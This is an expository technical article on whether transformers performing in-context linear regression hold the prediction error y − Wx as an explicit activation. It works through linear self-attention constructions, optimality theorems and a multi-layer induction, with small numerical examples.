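# Explicit error terms when attention performs gradient descent in context

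## In-context regression and the places an error could be

In-context learning is the ability of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, will usually produce the French translation of that word. It is hard to study how this works in a large model, because nobody can write down the exact rule that links the examples or the exact procedure that a good learner would apply to them.

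In-context regression is the task of predicting the label of a new input from example pairs in the prompt, without changing the network's weights. The textbook methods for regression are well understood, so researchers can compare a network's predictions directly with those of a known algorithm. The algorithm that comes up most often is gradient descent, which starts from a guess, computes the error on each label, and adjusts the guess to reduce the errors. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that earlier regression studies found, with one partial exception, a solver that is basically gradient descent. According to the paper, this is because attention multiplies inputs with one another, and the gradient of a linear regression consists of such products. But the paper also cites a result in which a transformer of this type approximates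 a closed-form solution, a formula that gives the answer without repeated correction. Accurate predictions alone therefore don't show that the errors exist anywhere inside the network.

### The task and its gradient

Each task has a hidden matrix $W^*$. The prompt contains $N$ input vectors $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ with their labels $y_i = W^* x_i$, followed by an unlabelled query input $x_q$. The network has to output $W^* x_q$. In most of its experiments, *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) uses inputs with ten coordinates drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, labels that are single numbers without noise, and ten pairs per prompt, which is just enough to determine $W^*$. It draws a new $W^*$ from a normal distribution for every task, so the network cannot memorise the answer during training and has to work out $W^*$, or do something equivalent,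 from the prompt.

Gradient descent keeps a current estimate, written $W$ without the star, and scores it by the squared loss

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

The gradient of this loss with respect to $W$ is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (W x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$. One step against the gradient, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step, gives

$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W x_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

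The bracket $y_i - W x_i$ is the prediction error, the target minus the current prediction. Multiplying it by $x_i^\top$ spreads the correction over the columns of $W$, with more going to columns whose input coordinate was large. Von Oswald and colleagues write the bracket as prediction minus target and put a minus sign in front of the sum, while *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) uses target minus prediction. Both give the same step. The sign matters only when someone looks for the bracket among a network's activations, the numbers it computes for each input.

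A small example that will be useful later has two pairs with single-number inputs, $x = 1$ with label 4 and $x = 2$ with label 8, so $W^* = 4$. We set $\eta/N = 0.1$ and start from $W = 0$. The errors are then 4 and 8, and the first step adds $0.1 \times (4 \cdot 1 + 8 \cdot 2) = 2$. At $W = 2$, the errors are 2 and 4, and the next step adds $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 1$, which brings $W$ to 3. For a query input of 5, the prediction goes from 0 to 10 to 15, approaching the true value of 20.

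### The prompt as columns

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, one for each token. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, arrange the regression prompt as a matrix whose columns are the tokens:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & \cdots & x_N & x_q \\ y_1 & y_2 & \cdots & y_N & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each example pair occupies one column, with the input on top and the label in the bottom coordinate, called the label entry. The last column is the query token, and its label entry starts at zero as a placeholder for the missing answer. This format is an experimental convenience. In ordinary text, an input and its label would arrive as separate tokens, and some earlier layer would have to combine them.

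After the last layer, researchers read the prediction from the label entry of the query token. Ahn and colleagues follow von Oswald and colleagues in flipping the entry's sign, whereas *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) uses it unchanged. Training penalises the squared difference between this prediction and the true label, but does not directly constrain the label entries of the example tokens. The values in those entries after a few layers arose either because they helped the query's prediction or as a by-product.

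### One layer of linear self-attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. (A standard transformer also has feed-forward layers, which work on each token separately; many regression studies leave them out.) Call the current vector of token $i$ $e_i$. A single attention head updates a token $j$ in four steps:

1. Three learned matrices turn the token vectors into queries, keys and values: $q_j = W_Q e_j$, $k_i = W_K e_i$ and $v_i = W_V e_i$. Every token has a query vector in this sense, including the examples, so "query vector" and "query token" are different things.
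2. The dot product $q_j \cdot k_i$ gives the attention score, a number for how strongly token $j$ draws on token $i$.
3. The layer multiplies each value vector by its score and sums the results.
4. A fourth learned matrix, the output matrix $P$, multiplies the sum, and the layer adds the result to $e_j$.

Without further ingredients this is linear self-attention:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i} (q_j \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

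In the set-ups of Ahn et al. and von Oswald et al., the sum includes only the example tokens, because the query token has no label to learn from.

Between the second and third steps, a standard layer also divides the scores by a constant and passes them through the softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to one. Token $j$ then receives a weighted average of the value vectors, with positive weights. Without the softmax, token $j$ receives a sum of the value vectors weighted by their scores. The layer subtracts a value vector if its score is negative, and doubling the query vector doubles the output. The layer is still not linear in the prompt as a whole, because every term multiplies a query, a key and a value, all of which come from the prompt.

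What researchers gain is a change in the order of multiplication. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that without the softmax the values and keys combine into one matrix, which then acts on the query vector:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_j) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_j .$$

Like the gradient step, the matrix in brackets is a sum over examples of one vector times another vector transposed. If the keys are the inputs $x_i$, the value vectors occupy the same position as the prediction errors in the gradient formula. Von Oswald and colleagues used this match to choose matrices that make one layer perform one gradient step. But a layer's value vectors may not contain the prediction errors, because two sums can be equal even when their individual terms differ.

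*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) drops the softmax to make the analysis tractable, which is a common reason for doing so. This simplification has some support when prompts are long, because *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) proves that the training of softmax attention on in-context regression approaches that of linear attention as the prompt grows. The difference is noticeable with the short prompts of the usual experiments. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with softmax layers still resembled gradient descent, but less closely than linear ones did.

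### Two words with two meanings each

Statisticians call $y - Wx$ the residual, but the word has another meaning in transformers. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the original input vector and the layer outputs the residual stream. Later layers apply a linear map to the stream to get their input ("reading") and add their output back ("writing"). What one layer has written persists until another layer cancels it. Every transformer has a residual stream, whether or not it ever computes $y - Wx$, so the stream's existence is not evidence of error correction. Calling $y - Wx$ the "prediction error" avoids confusing the two meanings.

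"Attention weights" is worse, because both meanings belong to the same layer. Von Oswald and colleagues write "self-attention weights" for the learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $P$, which are fixed after training and the same for every prompt. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) use "attention weights" for the softmax outputs that multiply the value vectors, which are computed anew for each prompt. Calling the matrices "projection matrices" and the computed numbers "attention scores" is clearer. Linear self-attention has no softmax, so it has no separate pre-softmax and post-softmax scores.

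The errors depend on the labels in the prompt, so an attention score could in principle contain them, but a projection matrix cannot, because it is fixed before the model receives the prompt. The $W$ in the gradient formula belongs to the small linear model that the network may be fitting, so the transformer's weights stay the same when $W$ updates during a run.

### Where the error could be

An explicit error is an activation at an identifiable place that equals the prediction error up to a fixed sign and scale, meaning the same factor for every example and every prompt. If the factor varied between prompts, the activation would only be related to the error. The definition allows any fixed sign and scale because a layer's behaviour does not determine them. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that only the products of the projection matrices matter. Doubling $W_V$ and halving $P$ doubles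 all the value vectors but leaves every output unchanged. Reversing the sign of both matrices flips the sign of the value vectors, again without changing the outputs.

A regression transformer offers four places for such an activation.

- The label entry. It holds $y_i$ at the input, and every layer can add to it. If the layers together add $-W x_i$, what remains there is the error, and the original label is no longer in that entry.
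- A scratch entry, meaning a spare coordinate that is zero at the input. Yang and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in hand-built transformers when there is no need to economise on coordinates: each layer writes only to entries that are still zero, so that later layers can see all earlier results. The label and the error could then stand side by side. The matrix $Z$ above has no such spare row, so the designer of the network has to provide one.
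- The value vector. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer construction has the error here, with its sign reversed. A value vector exists only while its layer is at work and never enters the residual stream as such, so a researcher who inspects nothing but the stream between layers would not come across it directly.
- The attention score. In the simplest constructions it is the dot product $x_i \cdot x_q$, which measures how similar two inputs are and involves no labels. Nothing in the form of a score requires that, however. For a single-number label, where $W$ is just a row of numbers $w$, the dot product of $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(-w, 1)$ is exactly $y_i - w \cdot x_i$.

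These places are easy to identify in small hand-built networks. In a trained network, a "place" in the residual stream may be a direction that runs across many coordinates, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating the whole stream along with the matrices that act on it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. In regression experiments, the researcher chooses the coordinate where the labels enter and the one where the prediction is read out, which partly fixes the location of the label entry but not that of a scratch entry.

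The network may also not represent the error anywhere. In a folded error, the output is what error correction would give, but no activation equals the error. In the two-pair example, gradient descent predicted 10 after one step and 15 after two, using the errors 2 and 4 to reach 15. But 15 is also 1.5 times 10, and the factor 1.5 equals $2 - 0.1 \times (1^2 + 2^2)$, which depends only on the inputs. A network could compute the first prediction from the labels and the factor from the inputs, then multiply them. It would agree with two steps of gradient descent on every prompt of this kind, whatever the labels, and it need not compute the errors 2 and 4. Comparing outputs with those of gradient descent therefore cannot distinguish such a network from one that computes the errors.

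An error found at one of the four places may still go unused. After the last layer, for instance, only the query token's label entry goes into the prediction, so the examples' label entries have no effect, even if they contain the exact prediction errors.

When a transformer does in-context regression as gradient descent would, does the prediction error $y_i - W x_i$ exist as an activation, in the label entry, a scratch entry, a value vector or an attention score, and does later computation read it from there? Or does the network only produce the outputs that error correction would give? The answer may differ between hand-built and trained networks, and between networks with one layer and those with several. It also affects what we can claim when we say that such a network represents an error.

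## One attention layer: the first error is the label itself

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that the resemblance between a gradient step and a layer of linear self-attention can be made exact. Their Proposition 1 gives projection matrices with which a single layer changes every label entry by the same amount as one gradient step would. The matrices also show where the prediction error is.

### The matrices

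Each matrix acts on a token's vector, which has the input $x$ on top and the label entry below:

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I .$$

$I$ is an identity matrix of the appropriate size, and $W_0$ is gradient descent's starting guess. The key and query matrices keep $x$ and erase the label, so the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the dot product $x_i \cdot x_j$. The value matrix erases the top part of the token and puts $W_0 x_i - y_i$ at the bottom, which is the starting guess's prediction error with its sign reversed. The output matrix $P$ only multiplies by the step size.

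Write $\ell_j$ for the label entry of token $j$. The layer changes it as follows:

$$\ell_j \leftarrow \ell_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)(x_i \cdot x_j) = \ell_j - \Delta W\, x_j ,$$

where $\Delta W$ is the change that one gradient step makes to $W_0$. The query token's label entry has to start at $-W_0 x_q$. It ends at $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$, and flipping the sign gives the prediction of the updated model.

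The earlier example used two pairs, $x = 1$ with label 4 and $x = 2$ with label 8, and $\eta/N = 0.1$. With $W_0 = 2$, the value vectors hold $2 - 4 = -2$ and $4 - 8 = -4$. For the query input 5, the scores are 5 and 10, so the weighted sum is $-2 \cdot 5 - 4 \cdot 10 = -50$, which $P$ scales to $-5$. The query's label entry goes from $-10$ to $-15$ and the prediction from 10 to 15, as in the second step of gradient descent.

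When $W_0$ is nonzero, this layer's value vectors contain an explicit error. A fixed matrix does the subtraction, and the layer immediately multiplies each resulting value vector by its score. But $W_0$ is part of a projection matrix, so it is the same for every prompt, and the error is that of a fixed guess rather than of anything the network has worked out from the examples.

The subtraction doesn't have to happen in the value vector, either. Only the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, so a designer could move the row $(W_0, -I)$ into $P$ along with the step size and make $W_V$ the identity, so that the value vectors are copies of the tokens. In the example, the layer would add up the inputs, $5 \cdot 1 + 10 \cdot 2 = 25$, and the labels, $5 \cdot 4 + 10 \cdot 8 = 100$, and $P$ would then compute $0.1 \times (2 \cdot 25 - 100) = -5$. The output for every prompt stays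 the same, but no activation equals the error on any single example.

### Starting from zero

In the usual prompt format, the query's label entry starts at zero instead of $-W_0 x_q$. Zero is the right starting value for every query input only if $W_0$ is zero. (An earlier layer could write $-W_0 x_q$ there, but a one-layer network doesn't have one.) Von Oswald and colleagues start gradient descent from $W_0 = 0$ in all their experiments. The value vector then holds just $-y_i$, and after the sign flip the prediction is

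$$\hat y_q = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

For the two pairs and the query input 5, this gives $0.1 \times (4 \cdot 5 + 8 \cdot 10) = 10$. The layer weights each label by the dot product of its input with the query input and adds up the results, without subtracting anything from the labels. The zero start also makes the query token's value vector zero, so there is no need to exclude that token from the sum.

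This layer arguably represents a prediction error. A model with $W = 0$ predicts zero for every input, so its error on example $i$ is $y_i - 0 = y_i$, which gradient descent multiplies by $x_i in its first step. The layer doesn't have to compute this error because it is already given as the label. It would be odd to say that the layer uses errors for every starting guess except $W = 0$.

The case for saying no is that the layer hasn't compared the labels with anything. As von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge, its formula is also a form of kernel smoothing, a method from Nadaraya and Watson in 1964 that predicts a new label by weighting the known labels by a measure of similarity (the kernel). Kernel smoothing can be explained without the idea of an error. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher derive the zero-start layer again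 and identify its formula with linear kernel regression. They claim only that the layer reproduces the prediction of one gradient step, and they warn against using the construction to explain in-context learning in practice because it leaves out the softmax and other standard components.

Von Oswald and colleagues reply that the kernel view is limited because it comes from looking at a single layer. They argue that successive layers in deeper networks keep transforming the targets and so minimise a loss over several steps. This is a reasonable defence of gradient descent as a description of deep networks, but not of a single layer.

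No experiment on a one-layer network with a zero start can distinguish the two readings, because the label and the error are equal on every prompt. The definition of an explicit error doesn't settle the question either. The label $y_i$ satisfies the definition when $W = 0$, but it is already in the prompt before any layer runs, so this isn't evidence of what the network computes. It is safer to say that the layer uses the labels, which are also the errors of a model that always predicts zero. Calling them errors adds information only once the network subtracts a nonzero prediction.

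### Errors that nothing reads

The zero-start layer does make such a subtraction, but at tokens that don't affect its output. The layer applies the same matrices to every token, so the example tokens get an update as well. At example token $j$, the label entry changes from $y_j$ to

$$y_j - W_1 x_j, \qquad \text{where} \quad W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top$$

is the linear model after one gradient step. This is the prediction error of the updated model, with the usual sign. In the two-pair example, $W_1 = 2$, and the label entries go from 4 and 8 to 2 and 4.

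Von Oswald and colleagues explain this as a change to the data instead of the model. After a gradient step, the difference between prediction and target on example $i$ is $(W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i$. Keeping the model at $W_0$ and moving the target to $y_i - \Delta W x_i$ gives the same difference, and the layer moves the target. If $W_0$ is nonzero, the new label entry is therefore not yet the error, because $W_0 x_i$ still has to be subtracted. With $W_0 = 2$, for example, the entries become 3 and 6, while the updated model's errors are 1 and 2.

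A one-layer network writes the errors at the example tokens at the same time as it writes the query's prediction, so the errors can't influence that prediction. A probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity off a network's activations, would still recover the errors perfectly from the example tokens. They have no function in this network, though a second layer could use them.

Training can succeed even if these unread errors are wrong. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, work out which matrix entries can influence a one-layer prediction. The last column of $W_K^\top W_Q$ cannot, because it multiplies the label entry of the token being updated, and that entry is zero at the query token. At an example token the entry holds the label, so nonzero values in the column would generally change the scores and make the subtraction incorrect.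 A one-layer network could thus predict as well as possible and still hold the wrong numbers at its example tokens. Zhang and colleagues set the irrelevant entries to zero. In the networks of von Oswald and colleagues, training starts from very small weights, and since the loss does not depend on this column, it should stay close to zero.

### What the best single layer computes

Proposition 1 shows that suitable matrices exist, but not that training would favour them. Three theoretical papers from 2023 address this question, one by Ahn and colleagues, one by Zhang and colleagues, and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* by Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma. All three study the expected squared error of a single linear self-attention head over random tasks. Each label is a single number, the dot product of the input $x_i$ with a hidden weight vector $w$, with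 or without noise. The inputs come from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.

| Result | Inputs | Hidden weights | Label noise | Preconditioner | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | covariance $\Sigma$ | covariance $I$ | none | $A$ (below) | These weights are a global minimum |
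| Mahankali and colleagues, main theorem | covariance $I$ | covariance $I$ | yes | a single number $\eta$ | Every global minimum computes this function |
| Mahankali and colleagues, second theorem | covariance $\Sigma$ | covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | yes | $\eta\,\Sigma^{-1}$ | Every global minimum computes this function |
| Zhang and colleagues | covariance $\Sigma$ | covariance $I$ | none | $A$ (below) | Training from a particular kind of start reaches these weights |

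In the setting that Ahn and colleagues share with Zhang and colleagues, the best layer predicts

$$\hat y_q = x_q^\top A \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i\right), \qquad A = \left[\Big(1 + \frac{1}{N}\Big)\Sigma + \frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{N}\, I\right]^{-1},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the sum of the input variances. The matrix $A$ is a preconditioner: it multiplies the gradient, so that the step can have a different size in each direction. Zhang and colleagues explain why an ordinary step isn't enough when the variances differ. With a long prompt, a plain step from zero predicts roughly $x_q^\top \Sigma w$ instead of $x_q^\top w$, so a coordinate with variance 4 counts four times as much as one with variance 1. For large $N$, $A$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ and cancels this distortion.

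For short prompts, the second term in the bracket makes the step smaller. With two independent coordinates of variance 4 and 1, $A$ multiplies them by 0.25 and 1 in the limit of long prompts, but only by about 0.20 and 0.63 when there are ten examples. If all variances are 1, $A$ is a single number and the step is ordinary gradient descent. With ten coordinates and ten examples, that number is $1/2.1$, about 0.48.

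The preconditioner doesn't introduce an error. It changes how much each label counts towards the prediction through the attention scores, while the value matrix in all three papers' optimal weights still selects only the label. Ahn and colleagues use $+y_i$ in the value vector and put the minus sign in the query-key matrix, which gives the same prediction as using $-y_i$ in the value vector.

Mahankali and colleagues have the strongest result about the function. The best predictor in their setting is ridge regression, a version of least squares that keeps the weights small to allow for noise. It requires a matrix inverse, which one layer of linear attention cannot compute. They show that the layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the layer's implied linear model and $\eta\sum_i y_i x_i$. A layer is therefore optimal if and only if its implied model is this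 sum, which is the result of one gradient step starting from zero weights.

This also determines the relevant weights, at least for inputs with more than one coordinate. In general, the row of the combined value and output matrices that feeds the prediction extracts $a \cdot x_i + b\,y_i$ from each example, and the score is $x_i^\top C x_q + y_i\,(c \cdot x_q)$. Their product includes the term $(a \cdot x_i)(x_i^\top C x_q)$, which contains no label. The optimal function has no such term, so $a$ or $C$ must be zero. If $C$ were zero, the layer's output would depend on each $x_i$ only through $a \cdot x_i$, which is not enough to produce $x_i \cdot x_q$. So $a$ must be zero. A nonzero $W_0$ would have to appear in $a$, so in this setting no optimal layer subtracts a starting prediction from the labels when computing its output.

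In the same paper, Mahankali and colleagues replace the linear rule behind the labels with a random nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights. They require only that the distribution of functions stays the same when the inputs are rotated or the function's sign is flipped. The optimal layer still performs one gradient step on a linear regression, although possibly with a different learning rate. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using any more complex structure in the labels. If so, a match with one gradient step partly reflects the limits of what a single linear-attention layer can compute, and is weak evidence that the layer corrects errors.

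Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches optimal weights even though the loss is not convex. Their proof requires the initial weights to be small enough, and the combined value and output matrix to start at zero except for the entry that carries labels to labels. The entries that would hold a nonzero $W_0$ therefore start at zero, so the theorem doesn't show that training would remove a nonzero $W_0$.

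They also show that the layer cannot adjust to a new input distribution, because $A$ depends on the inputs seen in training and stays fixed afterwards. The layer can handle any hidden weights in a new task, but if the inputs in a long prompt are all twice as large as in training, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$ is four times as large, and the prediction is about four times too big. The example tokens would then hold errors about three times the size of the labels, but a single layer has no further step in which to use them.

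### Trained single layers

Von Oswald and colleagues tested the match by training single layers on the task with ten input coordinates and ten examples, drawing new tasks in batches of 2,048. As a control, they used the layer from Proposition 1 with $W_0 = 0$ and chose its learning rate by a search over 10,000 tasks. They compared the two layers on 10,000 validation tasks and repeated the training with five random seeds.

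They measured the difference between the predictions and compared their sensitivities, meaning how much each prediction changes when one coordinate of the query input changes. Since the prediction is linear in $x_q$, the sensitivities are the weights of the linear model that the layer has in effect fitted to the prompt. After training, the predictions and the fitted models were almost identical. The trained layer and the control also had the same loss outside the training distribution. Both did badly on larger inputs because their step sizes were tuned to the original range. This shared failure is better evidence of a common rule than shared success would be, since many methods could succeed.

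Comparing the matrices is more informative here than comparing outputs, because matching outputs cannot show what is in the value vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues first removed the arbitrary scale by dividing the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the average of its diagonal and multiplying $P W_V$ by the same number. The trained matrices then looked the same as the constructed ones. A layer with matrices halfway between the two also had the same loss as either, which would be surprising if the trained layer worked differently. The constructed matrices have $W_0 = 0$, so the trained layer also builds its prediction from the labels alone, as expected from the theorems.

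When the researchers trained the layer on a fixed set of tasks instead of new ones, 128 tasks were too few for it to match gradient descent, while 8,192 gave an almost perfect match. For some random seeds, training made almost no progress for a long time before the loss suddenly dropped to that of gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these delays.

A second head had a different use in layers with a softmax. One softmax head could not match gradient descent, which von Oswald and colleagues attribute to the softmax adding a roughly constant amount to every score. Using two heads narrowed the gap considerably. Their query-key matrices had nearly opposite off-diagonal entries, which cancelled when added. Here the trained layer learns to subtract an unwanted effect of the softmax, not a prediction from a label.

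The last experiment applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had been trained for only a single pass. With full updates, the loss soon diverged for both the trained layer and gradient descent, because the best step size for a single step is too large for many. With each update multiplied by 0.75, the loss fell steadily over 50 passes, and the two curves were identical. This would have been impossible if the example tokens had kept their original labels, because every pass would have added the same amount to the query's prediction. In the two-pair example, the predictions with full updates would have been 10, 20, 30 and so on, when the true value is 20. For the loss to keep falling, each pass has to work from the error that remains after the previous passes, which the layer stores in the label entries of the example tokens.

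## Several layers: how the label entry comes to hold the error

In a one-layer network, the errors at the example tokens appear too late to affect the prediction, but a second layer receives them as input. Von Oswald et al. point out that copies of their layer can be stacked, so that each layer changes the regression targets again. In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, Ding, Levinboim et al. (2023) find this view unnatural, because regression normally changes the model and leaves the targets alone. They also consider the extension to several layers unclear. They instead prove what each label entry contains after every layer. If gradient descent starts from zero, an example's label entry always equals its prediction error.

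### The induction

Write $\ell_j^{(k)}$ for the label entry of token $j$ after $k$ layers, and $W_k$ for the linear model after $k$ steps of gradient descent from $W_0 = 0$. Every layer uses the zero-start matrices from the previous section, so the attention score is $x_i \cdot x_j$ and the value vector of example $i$ holds $-\ell_i^{(k)}$. The next layer then computes

$$\ell_j^{(k+1)} = \ell_j^{(k)} - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{(k)}\,(x_i \cdot x_j),$$

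where the sum includes only the example tokens. The claim is that at every depth

$$\ell_j^{(k)} = y_j - W_k x_j \ \text{ for the examples}, \qquad \ell_q^{(k)} = -W_k x_q \ \text{ for the query}.$$

This is true at the input, where $W_0 = 0$ and the entries are $y_j$ and 0. Suppose it is true after $k$ layers. Substituting it into the layer's formula gives

$$\ell_j^{(k+1)} = y_j - \Big[\,W_k + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - W_k x_i)\,x_i^\top\Big] x_j = y_j - W_{k+1}x_j ,$$

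because the square bracket is exactly the next gradient step. With 0 in place of $y_j$, the same line gives the query's entry. The claim therefore holds after $k+1$ layers, and so at every depth.

The explicit error now occurs in two of the four places. The label entry holds it between layers, and the next layer copies it, with its sign reversed, into the value vector. The earlier layers have subtracted $W_k x_j$ from $y_j$ step by step, each adding its own $-\Delta W\,x_j$ to the entry, so no single matrix performs the whole subtraction.

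### Two layers by hand

The earlier example, with labels 4 and 8 for the inputs 1 and 2, doesn't show this well because its labels lie exactly on the line $y = 4x$. The errors therefore stay proportional to the labels, and an error looks the same as a shrunken label. We keep the inputs but change the labels to 1 and 4, which no line through the origin fits. We take $\eta = 0.2$, so that $\eta/N = 0.1$, and a query input of 3.

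| | $W$ | Entry of example 1 | Entry of example 2 | Entry of the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | −2.7 |
| After layer 2 | 1.35 | −0.35 | 1.3 | −4.05 |

For the query, the scores are 3 and 6 in both layers. Layer 1 subtracts $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 6) = 2.7$ from its entry, and layer 2 subtracts $0.1 \times (0.1 \cdot 3 + 2.2 \cdot 6) = 1.35$. Example 1 has a score of 1 with itself and 2 with example 2, so layer 1 subtracts $0.1 \times (1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 0.9$ from its entry and layer 2 subtracts $0.1 \times (0.1 \cdot 1 + 2.2 \cdot 2) = 0.45$. Its entry becomes negative because the model now predicts 1.35 for a label of 1. Example 2 still has a positive error, so the two entries are no longer a single multiple of the labels.

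The second layer's contribution depends on these numbers. If a researcher added 1 to example 1's entry between the two layers, the prediction would rise by $0.1 \times 1 \times 3 = 0.3$, from 4.05 to 4.35. The same change after layer 2 would not affect the prediction.

Each further layer halves the distance between $W$ and its least-squares value of 1.8, so the prediction approaches 5.4. The examples' label entries approach −0.8 and 0.4. Ding and colleagues describe these entries as shrinking to zero, which is correct for the noise-free labels in their experiments. In general, the entries approach the errors that the best linear model still makes.

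### The same identity without gradient descent

The induction relies on the gradient step at every stage, so the identity might seem to be a consequence of gradient descent. A proof by Ahn and colleagues shows that it is more general. Their Lemma 1 is about a network with several layers, each with its own preconditioner $A_k$ in the query-key matrix. It establishes that the query's label entry after $k$ layers is $-w_k \cdot x_q$, where $w_0 = 0$ and

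$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \frac{1}{N}\,A_k \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - w_k \cdot x_i)\,x_i .$$

The lemma mentions only the query token. The label entries of the examples come up inside the proof, which considers what would happen with a different query:

1. Let the query token start with any input $x$ and any number $y$ in its label entry. The example tokens do not draw on the query token, so this choice has no effect on them.
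2. The layers add to the query's label entry, and the amount they add does not depend on what is already there. The entry after $k$ layers is therefore $y$ plus something that depends only on $x$ and the examples.
3. That something is linear in $x$, because the scores are. It can be written $\theta_k \cdot x$, with one vector $\theta_k$ for all possible queries.
4. Now let the query token be a copy of example $i$. The two tokens start out equal and every layer updates them equally, so they stay equal. The label entry of example $i$ must then be $y_i + \theta_k \cdot x_i$.

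The network's prediction for an input $x$ is $-\theta_k \cdot x$. An example's label entry is therefore its label minus the prediction the network would make, at this depth, if the example's input were the query. Ahn and colleagues derive this without using a gradient, then substitute it into the layer's formula and find that $w_k = -\theta_k$ follows the preconditioned gradient step.

The third step is the only one that needs linear scores. Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, do without it. If $f_k(x)$ is the network's prediction for the query input $x$ after $k$ layers, their equation 3.4 amounts to

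$$\ell_i^{(k)} = y_i - f_k(x_i).$$

In their Proposition 1, the attention score is a kernel $\mathcal{K}(x_i, x_j)$, a measure of similarity that equals a dot product between suitably transformed inputs. The layers then perform gradient descent on the function $f$ itself:

$$f_{k+1}(x) = f_k(x) + r_k\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(y_i - f_k(x_i)\big)\,\mathcal{K}(x_i, x),$$

with a step size $r_k$ for each layer. For the ordinary dot product, $f_k(x)$ is $W_k x$ and the formula is the one from the induction. Cheng and colleagues also extend the proposition to several attention heads with a different kernel in each. All the heads take their values from the same label entries, so they all use the same errors.

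Softmax attention is not a kernel in this sense, because it divides the exponentiated scores by a total that depends on the receiving token. Cheng and colleagues show that its update is the one above with an exponential kernel, divided by this total. Their proposition therefore doesn't cover softmax, but the identity still holds. An example and a query with the same input have the same total, so they still receive the same update, and the label entry still contains exactly the error $y_i - f_k(x_i)$, even though the step is not quite a gradient step.

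### What the identity needs

The copying argument works whenever a layer gives the same update to an example token and a query token with the same input. For this, both tokens must draw on the same set of examples, and the scores must not depend on the label entry of the token being updated, since that entry is the main difference between an example and a copy of it in the query position. Cheng and colleagues assume that the scores don't depend on any label entry, by setting the last row and column of the query and key matrices to zero.

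Suppose the scores depend on the label entry, so that the score in the two-pair example is $x_i(x_j + 2\ell_j)$ instead of $x_i x_j$. The query's label entry is zero at the input, so the first layer still predicts 2.7. But the examples' label entries become −1.7 and −5, whereas the actual errors are 0.1 and 2.2. This doesn't affect the prediction of a one-layer network, but a second layer would use the wrong numbers.

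Other parts of a standard transformer can also break the identity. For example, a feed-forward layer that changes the label entry according to its content would treat an example and a query differently. A feed-forward layer that transforms only the inputs preserves the identity, and von Oswald and colleagues use such a layer, $m$, before the attention layers to fit nonlinear functions. The label entries then contain $y_j - W_k\,m(x_j)$.

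The label entries hold the exact errors however good or bad the predictions are. If we reverse the sign of the step size in the two-pair example, each layer makes the fit worse. $W$ goes from 0 to −0.9 to −2.25, and the prediction for the query ends at −6.75. The label entries go from 1 and 4 to 1.9 and 5.8, and then to 3.25 and 8.5, which are exactly the model's errors at each stage. Lemma 1 places no condition on the preconditioners $A_k$, so a network with random preconditioners also contains the exact errors of its own predictions.

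The label entry must also hold the error that matches the loss. The label minus the prediction is the right quantity for gradient descent only because the loss is the squared difference. Wang, Convertino and colleagues (2024), in *On Understanding Attention-Based In-Context Learning for Categorical Data*, study labels that are categories, such as words. Each category has an embedding vector, and the current value of $f(x_i)$ determines how probable each category is. The error in the gradient step is then the embedding of the correct category minus the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.

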